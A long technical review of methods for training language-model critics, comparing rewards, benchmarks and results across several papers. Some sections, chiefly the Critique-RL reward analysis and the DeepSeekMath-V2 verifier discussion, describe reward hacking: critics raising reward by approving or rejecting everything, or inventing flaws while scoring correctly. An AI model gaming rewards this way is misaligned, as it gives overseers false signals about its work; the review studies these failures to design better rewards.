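On mathematics, reinforcement learning raised the critique grade by about a point, from 4.64 to 5.70 for solutions in words and from 5.21 to 6.21 for solutions written as programs. But the revision pass rate for mathematics and code fell from 19.33 to 19.26. Lan and colleagues attribute this to unstable measurement of revisions in these areas. They may be right, but the same instability weakens the case for pooling, because pooling looks best on this score. The critiques may instead have become more convincing to GPT-4 without becoming more useful to the actor.

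The critique grade for code without execution results also fell, from 5.56 to 5.33. On CriticBench, F1 rose by 0.51 points overall. It rose by 4.5 points in symbolic reasoning and 5.9 in algorithmic tasks, but fell by 2 points in commonsense reasoning and very slightly in mathematics and code.

The paper attributes this small overall gain to a performance ceiling, since GPT-4 itself reaches only 78.75. But Lin and colleagues also measured higher GPT-4 scores with other prompts, 81.62 when it answered without reasoning first and 86.04 when the prompt included a few worked examples. There was still room to improve, and MultiCritique's model was further behind GPT-4 than the 78.75 score suggests.

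### Stronger starting models

An appendix gives CriticBench results for three other models, after supervised fine-tuning only:

| Model | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-7B | 53.98 | 73.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.71 | 73.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.22 | 79.04 |

All three models improved, but by far less than the 50 points that InternLM2-7B gained. Llama-3-8B rose from 78.33 to 87.00 in mathematics but got worse in the other four areas. The appendix gives no critique grades or reinforcement learning results for these models, so the evidence that reinforcement learning helps comes from only one 7B model.

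Lan and colleagues report "limited gains" on Qwen2.5-72B without giving figures. They suggest that the model was already too good to improve much, since it beat GPT-4 on both benchmarks before any critique training. If so, it could learn little from the critiques of models from 2023 and early 2024.

Another experiment suggests that the training mostly brought out abilities the models already had. InternLM2.5-7B's F1 in mathematics rose from 59.46 to 88.44 after training without any mathematics or coding critiques, almost matching the 88.56 it reached with the full dataset. The model probably learned to look for errors and report them, and could already recognise many of the mathematical ones, since critiques of chat and essays can't have taught it to check mathematics.

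### GPT-4 as teacher and grader

GPT-4 wrote the notes, judged and merged the training critiques, and graded the finished critics. A critic could therefore get better critique and revision grades by learning GPT-4's preferences, including its mistaken ones.

CriticEval's main safeguard is giving GPT-4 a reference critique, which brings its ratings of critiques much closer to people's. GPT-4 is even more reliable at grading revisions, where its ratings correlated with human ratings at 82, close to the human average of 87. Lan and colleagues also found no sign that GPT-4 grades longer critiques higher when it has a reference.

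When InternLM2-20B revised answers to mathematics and coding problems, it solved 50.5% using the reference critiques and 10.3% using its own. The comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-4 had the correct answers when it drafted the references. Even so, the trained critic's pass rate of about 19%, measured with other revising models, leaves a lot of room for improvement. The MultiCritique results lack a control in which the model revises without a critique. This matters because a poor critique can be worse than none. In the CriticEval tests, models averaged 14.4% without a critique and 13.0% with their own.

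The references aren't independent of GPT-4 either, because people wrote them by editing its drafts. Annotators revised only about 25% of the drafts critiquing a single answer, according to *CriticBench* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early version of CriticEval that happened to share the other benchmark's name. If annotators overlook a GPT-4 mistake, the same mistake can appear in the training data, the reference and the grade.

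The human check of severity ratings found 77% agreement, but it didn't test GPT-4's grades, so it doesn't resolve this question. The four original critics agreed with one another on severity at about the same rate, 78%.

The three scores that need no GPT-4 grade are more informative. Answer keys determine the revision pass rate, while score correlation and F1 rely on labels that GPT-4 helped produce and people reviewed. All three rose with supervised fine-tuning, so GPT-4's grading preferences alone can't explain that improvement. With reinforcement learning, the pass rate and F1 barely changed and the gain in score correlation is doubtful, so the evidence for better critiques comes mainly from GPT-4's grades.

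One result counts against the worry about circularity. GPT-4 graded the unfiltered critic lower than the supervised model, even though the unfiltered critic was trained most directly on GPT-4's preferences. When GPT-4 has a reference critique to compare against, its grades evidently don't just follow its preferences from data preparation.

### Where critics stand now

The MultiCritique experiments used comparison models from 2023 and 2024, including a November 2023 version of GPT-4. "Approaching GPT-4" was a good result for a 7B model then, but it's a low standard for a critic in 2026.

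Newer benchmarks use harder material. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians checked 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. A critic has to judge every step, and its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones. A critic that flags every step or approves every step therefore scores zero.

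GPT-5 scored 85.8 on this task and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.1. Qwen2.5-72B, which had beaten GPT-4 on CriticBench, scored 26.4, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.8. The weaker critics approved nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues didn't test a MultiCritique critic, but these results show that a high score on CriticBench is weak evidence of skill at finding errors in difficult proofs. Size doesn't fully explain the gap, since gpt-oss-20B, which is newer and much smaller than Qwen2.5-72B, scored 70.9. Finding the first error in a solution was harder than judging the steps, and even GPT-5 scored only 69.7.

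*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests critics on expert-graded solutions from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It also uses repeated self-critique to generate deceptive proofs, which are harder test cases than proofs with ordinary mistakes.

Long documents are difficult too. *FLAWS* (2025) contains 713 examples, in each of which a language model inserted an error into a scientific paper. The best critic identified only 39.1% of the errors, even with ten guesses per paper. Models have improved since then, so the current figure is probably higher.

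In all these tests, the critic is told to look for errors. Models do much worse without that instruction. *RPCBench* (2026) gives models recommendation requests that contain a false premise. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each detected the problem in 58% to 60% of cases. When they did, they usually located it accurately, scoring around 0.9 out of 1. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests models that process images as well as text. Those models raised no objection to about two-thirds of the flawed inputs, and the differences between model families seemed to depend more on training than on size.

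Telling whether something went wrong can also be much easier than explaining why. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), critics judge individual robot actions. Frontier models could generally tell whether an action had succeeded, but had more trouble identifying the physical cause of a failure. A small open model that learned from a frontier model's critiques identified causes better than every proprietary model except GPT-6 Astra, which cost more than 30 times as much to run. Training a specialised critic can evidently still be worthwhile, at least for a narrow task with many outputs to check.

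## Can a critic be rewarded for the revisions it leads to?

On tasks with an answer key, a critic can be rewarded for the revisions it leads to, and it then helps the actor more than a critic trained only on example critiques. But rewarding revisions alone does little to teach a critic which answers are wrong, so the better methods also reward the critic for judging answers correctly. These methods use revisions to compute the reward, while MultiCritique used them only to filter its training data.

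### The loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. The actor answers a question.
2. The critic reads the question and the answer, then writes a critique that includes a verdict of right or wrong.
3. The actor reads the critique and writes a revision.
4. The answer key checks the revision, and the result becomes the critic's reward.

The actor usually stays fixed, so only the critic learns. After training, the critic works without the answer key.

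A single revision is a noisy measure of a critique's quality, because the actor can succeed despite a bad critique or fail despite a good one. If a critique leads to a correct revision 30% of the time, the reward from one revision has a standard deviation of 0.46. Averaging over eight revisions reduces that to 0.16. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) reports that adding an estimate based on several revisions made Qwen2.5-7B better at both critiquing and solving mathematics problems.

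### Learning from unit tests

Xie and colleagues call their method CTRL. The actor and the critic both start from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, and training uses 18,820 competition problems. The reward is 1 if the revised program passes every unit test and 0 otherwise.

An untrained critic rarely writes a critique that leads to a working program, so reinforcement learning has few successes to learn from. Xie and colleagues therefore start with supervised fine-tuning. They run each program and give the critic a hint based on the result, such as the error message or a failed test's input and expected output. The critic uses the hint to write its critique but must not mention the hint. They then train the critic on these critiques with the hints removed, so that it learns to find the same faults by reading the code. Finally, they train the critic with GRPO, using eight critiques per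 program.

The results below are for CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. All figures are percentages of all problems, after one revision.

| Source of the critique | Programs that pass | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic after supervised fine-tuning | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
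| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |

The supervised critic led the actor to break nearly two in five of its working programs. Reinforcement learning cut that share to about one in nine, and this reduction accounts for almost two-thirds of the 3.4-point gain from reinforcement learning. The final critic did as well as an untrained critic that could see the test results.

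After five rounds of critique and revision, the pass rate rose from 7.88% to 16.24%, a gain of 8.4 points. The paper's headline gain of 106.1% is relative to the initial rate. Gains were smaller on easier benchmarks, where one revision raised the pass rate from 30.5% to 33.2% on LiveCodeBench and from 77.8% to 78.8% on MBPP+.

CTRL's critic also raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%, although it hadn't been trained with GPT-4o. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained Qwen model (35.4%) than with CTRL's (33.4%).

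Supervised fine-tuning raised the F1 score for the critic's verdicts, averaged over passing and failing programs, from 61.2 to 68.6, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 69.1. The critic seems to have learned to judge programs mainly from the test results used to create its supervised data.

### Learning from mathematics answers

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) started from the opposite problem, a critic that gives good verdicts but unhelpful advice. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, the share of correct verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the actor's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. They found that the critic often reached a correct verdict through faulty reasoning and gave vague suggestions.

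That 80.6% may also be less impressive than it looks. The actor got about 86% of these problems wrong, so if the test used a representative sample of its answers, a critic that rejected all of them would have scored higher.

RefCritic's reward has one part for the verdict and another for the revisions:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict correct}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{wrong answer, correctly rejected}]\;\frac{k}{8}$$

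Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the number of correct revisions out of eight. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic gets a reward of 1 for approving a right answer, between 1 and 2 for rejecting a wrong one, and 0 for any incorrect verdict. It therefore gets no reward for good advice if its verdict is wrong. Once the critic is trained, the actor revises only the answers the critic rejects, so right answers that the critic approves stay unchanged.

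Generating eight revisions for every critique takes a lot of compute, so Tang and colleagues trained with $\lambda = 0$ for 600 steps, rewarding only verdicts, and then with $\lambda = 1$ for 300. The whole procedure raised accuracy on AIME25 from 14.4% to 21.2% with Qwen2.5-14B, and from 49.1% to 56.3% with a 14B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

An ablation on Qwen2.5-14B separates the two parts of the reward. It shows the actor's accuracy after one critique and revision:

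| Critic's training | AIME25 | AIME24 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward, first stage | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Verdict reward, both stages | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The verdict reward alone added 4.6 to 7.0 points, and the revision reward added another 1.3 to 2.1 with training otherwise the same. For the reasoning model, the second stage raised accuracy by 1.2 points on AIME25 but slightly lowered it on the other two benchmarks.

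Critiques also got much longer during reinforcement learning, from about 500 tokens to 3,500 for Qwen2.5-14B. Some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning. The longer critiques seem to locate errors better. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, the Qwen critic's F1 rose from 49.7 to 68.0, although it was trained without labels for individual steps.

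### Three rewards that depend on the revision

Critique-RL, which Xi and colleagues published at ICLR in 2026, examines why revision rewards train poor judges. Let $c$ be 1 if the actor's first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c'$ be the same for the revision. The team tried three rewards:

- $r_{\text{refine}} = c'$, which rewards a correct revision.
- $r_\Delta = c' - c$, which rewards the change in correctness.
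- $r_{\text{correction}}$, which gives 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one, and 0 whenever the revision is wrong.

| What happens to the answer | $r_{\text{refine}}$ | $r_\Delta$ | $r_{\text{correction}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| It is fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It is broken | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| It stays wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The critic doesn't control the first answer, so the useful comparisons are between outcomes with the same starting point. If the first answer is wrong, fixing it raises the reward by 1 under all three definitions. If the first answer is right, making it wrong lowers the reward by 1 under $r_{\text{refine}}$ and $r_\Delta$, but by only 0.2 under $r_{\text{correction}}$.

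Suppose a critic can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and the actor gets 66 of 100 questions right. The critic can approve every answer, which leaves them all unchanged, or ask for changes to every answer. If asking for changes fixes 30% of the wrong answers and breaks 60% of the right ones, the second option fixes about 10 answers and breaks about 40.

Under $r_{\text{refine}}$ or $r_\Delta$, asking for changes gains 10 in reward and loses 40, so the critic does better by approving everything. Under $r_{\text{correction}}$, the 40 broken answers reduce the reward by only 8 in total, so asking for changes increases the critic's reward even though the actor's accuracy falls from 66% to about 37%.

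Xi and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a critic based on Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, which consists of primary-school word problems. With $r_{\text{refine}}$ and $r_\Delta$, the actor changed fewer right answers to wrong ones as training went on, but it corrected few additional wrong answers. With $r_{\text{correction}}$, it corrected more wrong answers but kept changing right ones to wrong ones. Under every reward, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

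A critic that could tell right answers from wrong ones would score higher under all three rewards. But the revision is only indirect evidence of whether the critic's verdict was right. The critic gets no reward for correctly rejecting an answer if the actor then fails to fix it, and no penalty for wrongly rejecting one if the actor ignores the critique. It can raise its reward more easily by becoming generally more cautious or more demanding.

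### Training in two stages

Xi and colleagues train the verdict first. In Stage I, the critic's reward $r_{\text{dis}}$ is 1 if its verdict on the first answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. No revision is necessary. The critic $\pi_{\text{I}}$ starts as a copy of the supervised critic $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_{\text{dis}} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{I}})\right]$$

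The KL term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, weighted by $\beta$. Stage II starts from the Stage I critic and adds the revision reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1 r_{\text{dis}} - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{I}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{II}})\right]$$

Because the second stage keeps $r_{\text{dis}}$, the critic still gets some reward for a correct verdict when the actor can't use its advice. The penalty now keeps the critic close to the Stage I model, which helps it retain what it learned about judging answers.

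One of the paper's examples shows what the second stage adds. The Stage I critic correctly labels a solution as wrong but gives a poor suggestion, and the actor's revision is wrong too. For the same solution, the Stage II critic's feedback also includes a way to fix the error, and the revision is correct.

### How much did the two stages help?

The main experiments use an actor and a critic built from the same base model. Besides GSM8K, they cover MATH, which contains competition problems, and AQuA, which contains multiple-choice algebra questions. The table gives the actor's accuracy, measured after one revision when there is a critic. In the table, "CTRL" refers to Xie and colleagues' reinforcement learning method applied to these smaller models.

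| Model and task | No critic | Supervised critic | CTRL | Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MATH | 36.9 | 44.2 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 66.0 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 75.9 |
| 3B, AQuA | 50.0 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 56.7 |
| 7B, MATH | 45.7 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 58.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 75.7 | 78.8 | 81.4 | 87.7 |
| 7B, AQuA | 63.4 | 59.5 | 65.0 | 65.8 |

Critique-RL's headline gain of 9.02 points is the 7B model's average improvement over having no critic. CTRL gained 5.1 points on the same three tasks, so Critique-RL's average margin over CTRL is about 3.9 points. That margin is 6.4 points on GSM8K but only 0.8 on AQuA.

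The critic's verdicts improved more than the actor's accuracy did. For the 3B model on MATH, discriminability was 66.5 with the supervised critic, 69.3 with CTRL and 82.8 with Critique-RL. Since the actor gets 63.1% of these problems wrong, a critic that rejected every answer would have scored 63.1, only 3.4 points below the supervised critic.

An ablation on the 3B model removes or replaces parts of the method:

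| Version | MATH accuracy | MATH discriminability | AQuA accuracy | AQuA discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| Stage II only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Stage I only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| No verdict reward or KL penalty in Stage II | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| $r_\Delta$ in Stage II | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 | 68.4 |
| $r_{\text{correction}}$ in Stage II | 47.7 | 82.0 | 54.7 | 68.4 |

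Compared with the supervised critic, Stage I raised discriminability on MATH by 12 points but accuracy by less than 2. The actor evidently needs more than good verdicts to repair its work. Skipping Stage I lowered the MATH score by only a point, so including the verdict reward seems to matter more than introducing it first. Once the critic had learned to judge answers, even the reward that had produced critics that prompted needless changes worked nearly as well as $r_{\text{refine}}$.

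Many of these differences are small enough to be noise. For a given first answer, $r_\Delta$ and $r_{\text{refine}}$ differ only by a constant. The reinforcement learning algorithm, RLOO, compares each sample's reward with the average of the others, which cancels the constant if the samples are critiques of the same answer. The two rewards should then train the same critic, yet their AQuA results differ by 2.8 points, or seven of the 254 test questions. In another test, changing $\beta_1$ from 0.90 to 0.88 moved accuracy on GSM8K by 1.3 points. (The paper gives $\beta_1$ as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in this appendix.)

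There is better evidence for the order of training in Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to write web pages, critique them and revise them, with browser tests as the answer key. Their verdict reward averages accuracy on satisfied and failed requirements, so a critic gains nothing by rejecting everything. The scores below are for revised pages on two benchmarks:

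| Critic's reward | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Improvement after revision only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdicts first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

Using both rewards from the start did no better than the best single reward on either benchmark. Starting with verdicts beat every alternative, by at least 4.3 points on WebGen-Bench.

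Repeating both of Critique-RL's stages also helped. For the 3B model on MATH, a second Stage I raised accuracy from 48.6 to 49.5, and a second Stage II raised it to 51.0. Discriminability rose from 82.8 to 86.5. The second round doubled the training, and there was no comparison with a CTRL critic trained for equally long, so the gain may come partly from the extra steps.

### Do the critics transfer?

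On tasks outside the training data, the 7B critic raised accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7% on SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, and from 19.4% to 21.4% on TheoremQA, which asks university-level questions in science and finance. CTRL reached 85.1% on SVAMP and 21.1% on TheoremQA, so the two methods were almost equal on the harder benchmark.

Xi and colleagues also paired the 7B critic with Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger actor. Accuracy rose from 79.1 to 80.3 on a 500-problem subset of MATH and from 21.4 to 23.5 on TheoremQA. CTRL's critic added 0.3 points or less on each.

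The 72B actor gets 21.4% of TheoremQA right, so a critic that approved every answer would have a discriminability (the percentage of answers it judges correctly) of 21.4. CTRL's critic scored 21.1 and the supervised critic 23.0, which suggests that both approved nearly every answer. Critique-RL's critic scored 46.6, about twice as high, but a critic that rejected every answer would have scored 78.6.

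In one test on TheoremQA, most of the gain probably came from letting the actor try again. The actor was a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. CTRL's critic again scored about the same as a critic that approved every answer would, yet the actor's accuracy rose from 21.6 to 29.0. Critique-RL's critic judged answers far better, but raised accuracy only slightly more, to 30.4.

### What the second model adds

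These methods get most of their supervision from the answer key, which determines which verdicts are correct and which revisions succeed. The actor turns a critique into a new answer that can be checked against the key. In RefCritic's matched ablation, rewarding revisions as well as verdicts improved results by up to 2.1 points over rewarding verdicts alone.

A developer could also use the answer key to train the actor directly. Xi and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. Reinforcement learning raised the actor's accuracy from 45.7% to 49.8%, and a majority vote over 12 answers from the trained actor reached 56.8%. With Critique-RL, the untrained actor reached 58.4% after one critique and revision, so generating more text doesn't fully explain the gain. But SCoRe, which trains one model to correct its own answers, reached 56.5%, which suggests that a separate critic added about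 two points on this test.

*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) reports results less favorable to training only the critic. With Qwen3-8B on six programming benchmarks, the average score was 40.1 after supervised fine-tuning. Using a trained critic to choose among a fixed actor's programs raised it to 42.5, while training the actor on the unit tests instead raised it to 44.9. Training both together raised it to 48.3. The critic in the fixed-actor test ranked programs rather than guiding revisions, so these results don't directly contradict Xi and colleagues' result, but they suggest that a critic works best when the actor is trained too.

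Meng and colleagues included a control that most of the other studies lack, a model trained to revise without any critique. It scored 40.0 on WebRise, against 41.5 for the full method, and 26.7 on WebGen-Bench, against 38.9. The critique therefore added 1.5 points on the first benchmark and 12.2 on the second, though both test whether web pages work.

If the actor keeps learning, its mistakes change and the critic's advice can go out of date. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, found that a frozen critic became less useful as the actor improved, so they trained the two together. Their critic's reward grows with the difficulty of the improvement:

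$$r = \ln\frac{1 - s_0 + \eta}{1 - s_1 + \eta}$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the actor's scores before and after revision, and $\eta$ is a small constant. Ignoring $\eta$, raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 gives the critic a reward of 0.69, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 gives 0.06. On four sets of interactive tasks, including online shopping and household chores, joint training raised Qwen3-4B's average score to 77.9, compared with 70.6 for training the actor alone.

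Bad criticism makes a right answer wrong only if the actor accepts it, so the harm depends partly on the actor. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains the actor, using templates that challenge, question or support its answer without revealing the correct one. The reward is 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right one. Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy after criticism rose from 45.4 to 55.6 on three science benchmarks. Rewarding only the final answer produced little improvement from the first answer to the second.

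Xie et al. and Tang et al. instruct their critics not to give away the answer, and Tang et al. also filter critiques that do so out of the supervised data. But none of the rewards in CTRL, RefCritic or Critique-RL penalises giving it away. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) describes a possible penalty, designed for a model that rewrites questions to help another model solve them. A judge model measures how predictable the correct answer is before and after the rewrite, and the rewriter loses reward if predictability jumps past a threshold. For the pencil problem, "the answer is 19" would cause a much larger jump than "work out the total first". But a good critique also makes the correct answer more predictable, so the threshold would need careful tuning.

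The answer key also can't show whether a critique's reasoning is sound, since an actor may ignore a false explanation and still find the right answer. Xi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct solutions and 600 critiques that had led to successful fixes, and it rated 93.3% of the critiques as high quality. The sample excluded critiques that failed to help, so this figure is weak evidence of how good the critic's advice is in general.

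## How can critics be trained where there is no answer key?

A judge model can replace the answer key. It can compare the actor's answers before and after revision, check whether the flaws a critique identifies are real, or score the critique and revision together. Critics have improved with each kind of reward, but outside mathematics and code, most of the evidence for this comes from evaluations by other models.

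### Comparing answers before and after revision

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, score a critique by how often a judge prefers the revisions it leads to. They call the method RCO and the score critique utility:

$$\mathrm{CU}(c) = P(y \succ y_0) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s(y_j, y_0)$$

Here $y_0$ is the original answer and $y_1, \dots, y_M$ are the revisions the actor writes given critique $c$, with $M = 5$. The preference score $s$ is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares each revision with the original in both orders, because judges can favor an answer for its position. If a critique recommends taking the basil out of the fridge, and the judge prefers the revision in eight of the ten comparisons and the original in the other two, the critique's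 utility is 0.8.

RCO samples four critiques of each answer before training starts, then minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(c_i)}{p(c_i)} + \log Z - \frac{\mathrm{CU}(c_i)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

where $N$ is 4, $p$ is the starting critic, $p_\theta$ is the critic in training, and $Z$ is the average of $\exp(\mathrm{CU}/\beta)$ over the four critiques. The loss is zero when each critique's probability has changed by a factor of $\exp(\mathrm{CU}/\beta)/Z$. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the experiments, a critique with a utility of 0.8 should gain on one with 0.6 by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. A single reversed judgement out of ten moves the utility by 0.1 and the target by a factor of 2.7, so the judge's mistakes matter.

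Yu and colleagues trained five critics, each with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code. For comparison, they also trained the same critics on the same judge's direct preferences between critiques, without any revisions. The table shows results for the Llama-3-8B critic, averaged over five actors. GPT-4 made the preference judgements, and accuracy on GSM8K and MATH was measured against answer keys.

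| Source of the critique | Revision preferred (%) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | – | 42.1 | 17.1 |
| None, actor revises alone | 72.6 | 54.4 | 22.9 |
| Untrained critic | 75.8 | 58.1 | 25.4 |
| Critic trained on preferences between critiques | 72.9 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| RCO | 84.3 | 71.0 | 32.3 |
| Untrained Llama-3-70B critic | 82.2 | 76.1 | 36.9 |

RCO raised the preference rate on all five tasks, with gains ranging from 5 points for code to 12 for question answering. The accuracy gains are more convincing, because they show that a reward based only on a judge's preferences can increase the number of correct answers. However, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, can probably solve most of these problems itself, so in mathematics it may have worked much like an answer key. The result is weaker evidence for how well the method works on tasks the judge can't do.

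The last two rows also show that preferences can mislead. On mathematics alone, GPT-4 gave the RCO critic and the untrained 70B critic the same preference rate, 76.2%, yet accuracy on both benchmarks was about 5 points higher with the 70B critic.

People found revisions easier to judge than critiques, which supports basing the reward on revisions. Three doctoral students compared outputs for 200 answers, and any two of them agreed on 74% to 80% of the revisions but on 59% to 63% of the critiques. Their preferences between critiques were also a poor guide to which revisions they preferred. They preferred RCO's critiques to those of the critic trained on direct preferences by 38% to 30%, with the rest tied, but preferred the resulting revisions by 48% to 27%. According to Yu and colleagues, the direct-preference critic wrote richer analyses but vaguer suggestions, and when critiquing a summary,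 it once criticised the summarised article instead.

RCO didn't need an especially good judge. Yu and colleagues repeated the training with other judges and measured each one's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference judgements. The trained critic's preference rate was 84.7% with GPT-4o as judge. It was 82.6% when the untrained critic, whose RewardBench accuracy was only 69.7%, judged revisions made from its own critiques. Even a judge with 54.2% accuracy, barely better than chance, produced a critic with a preference rate of 77.5%. Averaging ten judgements removes much of a weak judge's random error.

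### Checking whether the flaws are real

A good revision doesn't show that the critique was accurate. For mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, reward the accuracy of the critique itself. Their critic, which they call a verifier, lists the flaws in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematical experts first scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier earns

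$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case. A verifier that invents a different error and also gives 0.5 earns the full reward. To prevent this, experts also rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model on those ratings. This meta-verifier writes a meta-critique, checking whether each reported flaw exists and whether the flaws justify the score. The verifier's reward then becomes

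$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating of 0, 0.5 or 1. Because the terms multiply, an analysis whose only reported flaw is invented earns nothing, even with the right score.

The meta-verifier doesn't penalise missed errors. Its instructions are to accept an analysis that reports no flaws even if the proof is obviously wrong. MultiCritique's penalties don't cover missed errors either, but here the experts' scores partly make up for this, since a verifier that gives 1 to a proof worth 0 gets an $R_{\text{score}}$ of 0. A verifier can still get the full reward if it finds only one of two fatal errors.

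Adding the meta-verifier raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The verifier therefore seems to have learned to invent fewer flaws without getting better at scoring proofs. The same meta-verifier that had supplied the verifier's reward also measured the quality of the analyses.

Training relied less on human labels as it went on, and in the last two rounds an automatic procedure replaced them entirely. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many analyses, and the meta-verifier checked those that reported flaws. If it confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof received a 1. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels matched expert judgement well, but give no figures.

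Repeated checking works if the verifier sometimes detects the flaw. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of detecting it, 32 analyses will detect it at least once 97% of the time. If the verifier never detects that kind of flaw, the proof gets a score of 1 and the next verifier learns to accept it.

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train an actor that writes proofs. The actor solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad using a large search over candidate proofs, according to experts who assessed the proofs. The verifier's rewards were evidently useful, but this result doesn't isolate the meta-verifier's contribution.

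In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) later separated the two rewards by training one verifier on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons. The second rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first, and was about as accurate on valid ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is just a few proofs. The judge also had an expert's analysis of each proof for comparison, so this reward is closer to an answer key than DeepSeek's.

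The expert analysis matters a great deal. Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, as the judge. With the expert's analysis, its ratings agreed with human ratings 96.7% of the time. When it judged proofs without an expert analysis, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones.

Checking reasons is even more important when a critic compares two answers, because it can pick the better one half the time by guessing. *EnGRICH* trains such critics on 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 have human critiques. A second model learns from those critiques to list the key points that a good critique should cover. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and $1 + \lambda q$ for a right one, where $\lambda$ is a weight and

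$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Here $m$ is the number of key points the critique covers correctly, $u$ the number it misses and $e$ the number it gets wrong. If there are four key points, a critique that covers two correctly and misses two scores $q = 0.67$, while one that covers two correctly and gets two wrong scores 0.5. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, this reward directly penalises a critique for leaving out key points. The trained critics beat the comparable methods on seven benchmarks, including two for writing.

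### Why a critique's value depends on the actor

An accurate critique helps only if the actor can use it. In the RCO experiments, critiques helped some actors much more than others. When Llama-2-7B revised alone, GPT-4 preferred its revisions 58.7% of the time, compared with 82.6% when it used critiques from RCO's Llama-3-8B critic. For Llama-3-70B, the rate was 87.5% alone, 89.1% with the same critic, and 85.5% with its own critiques.

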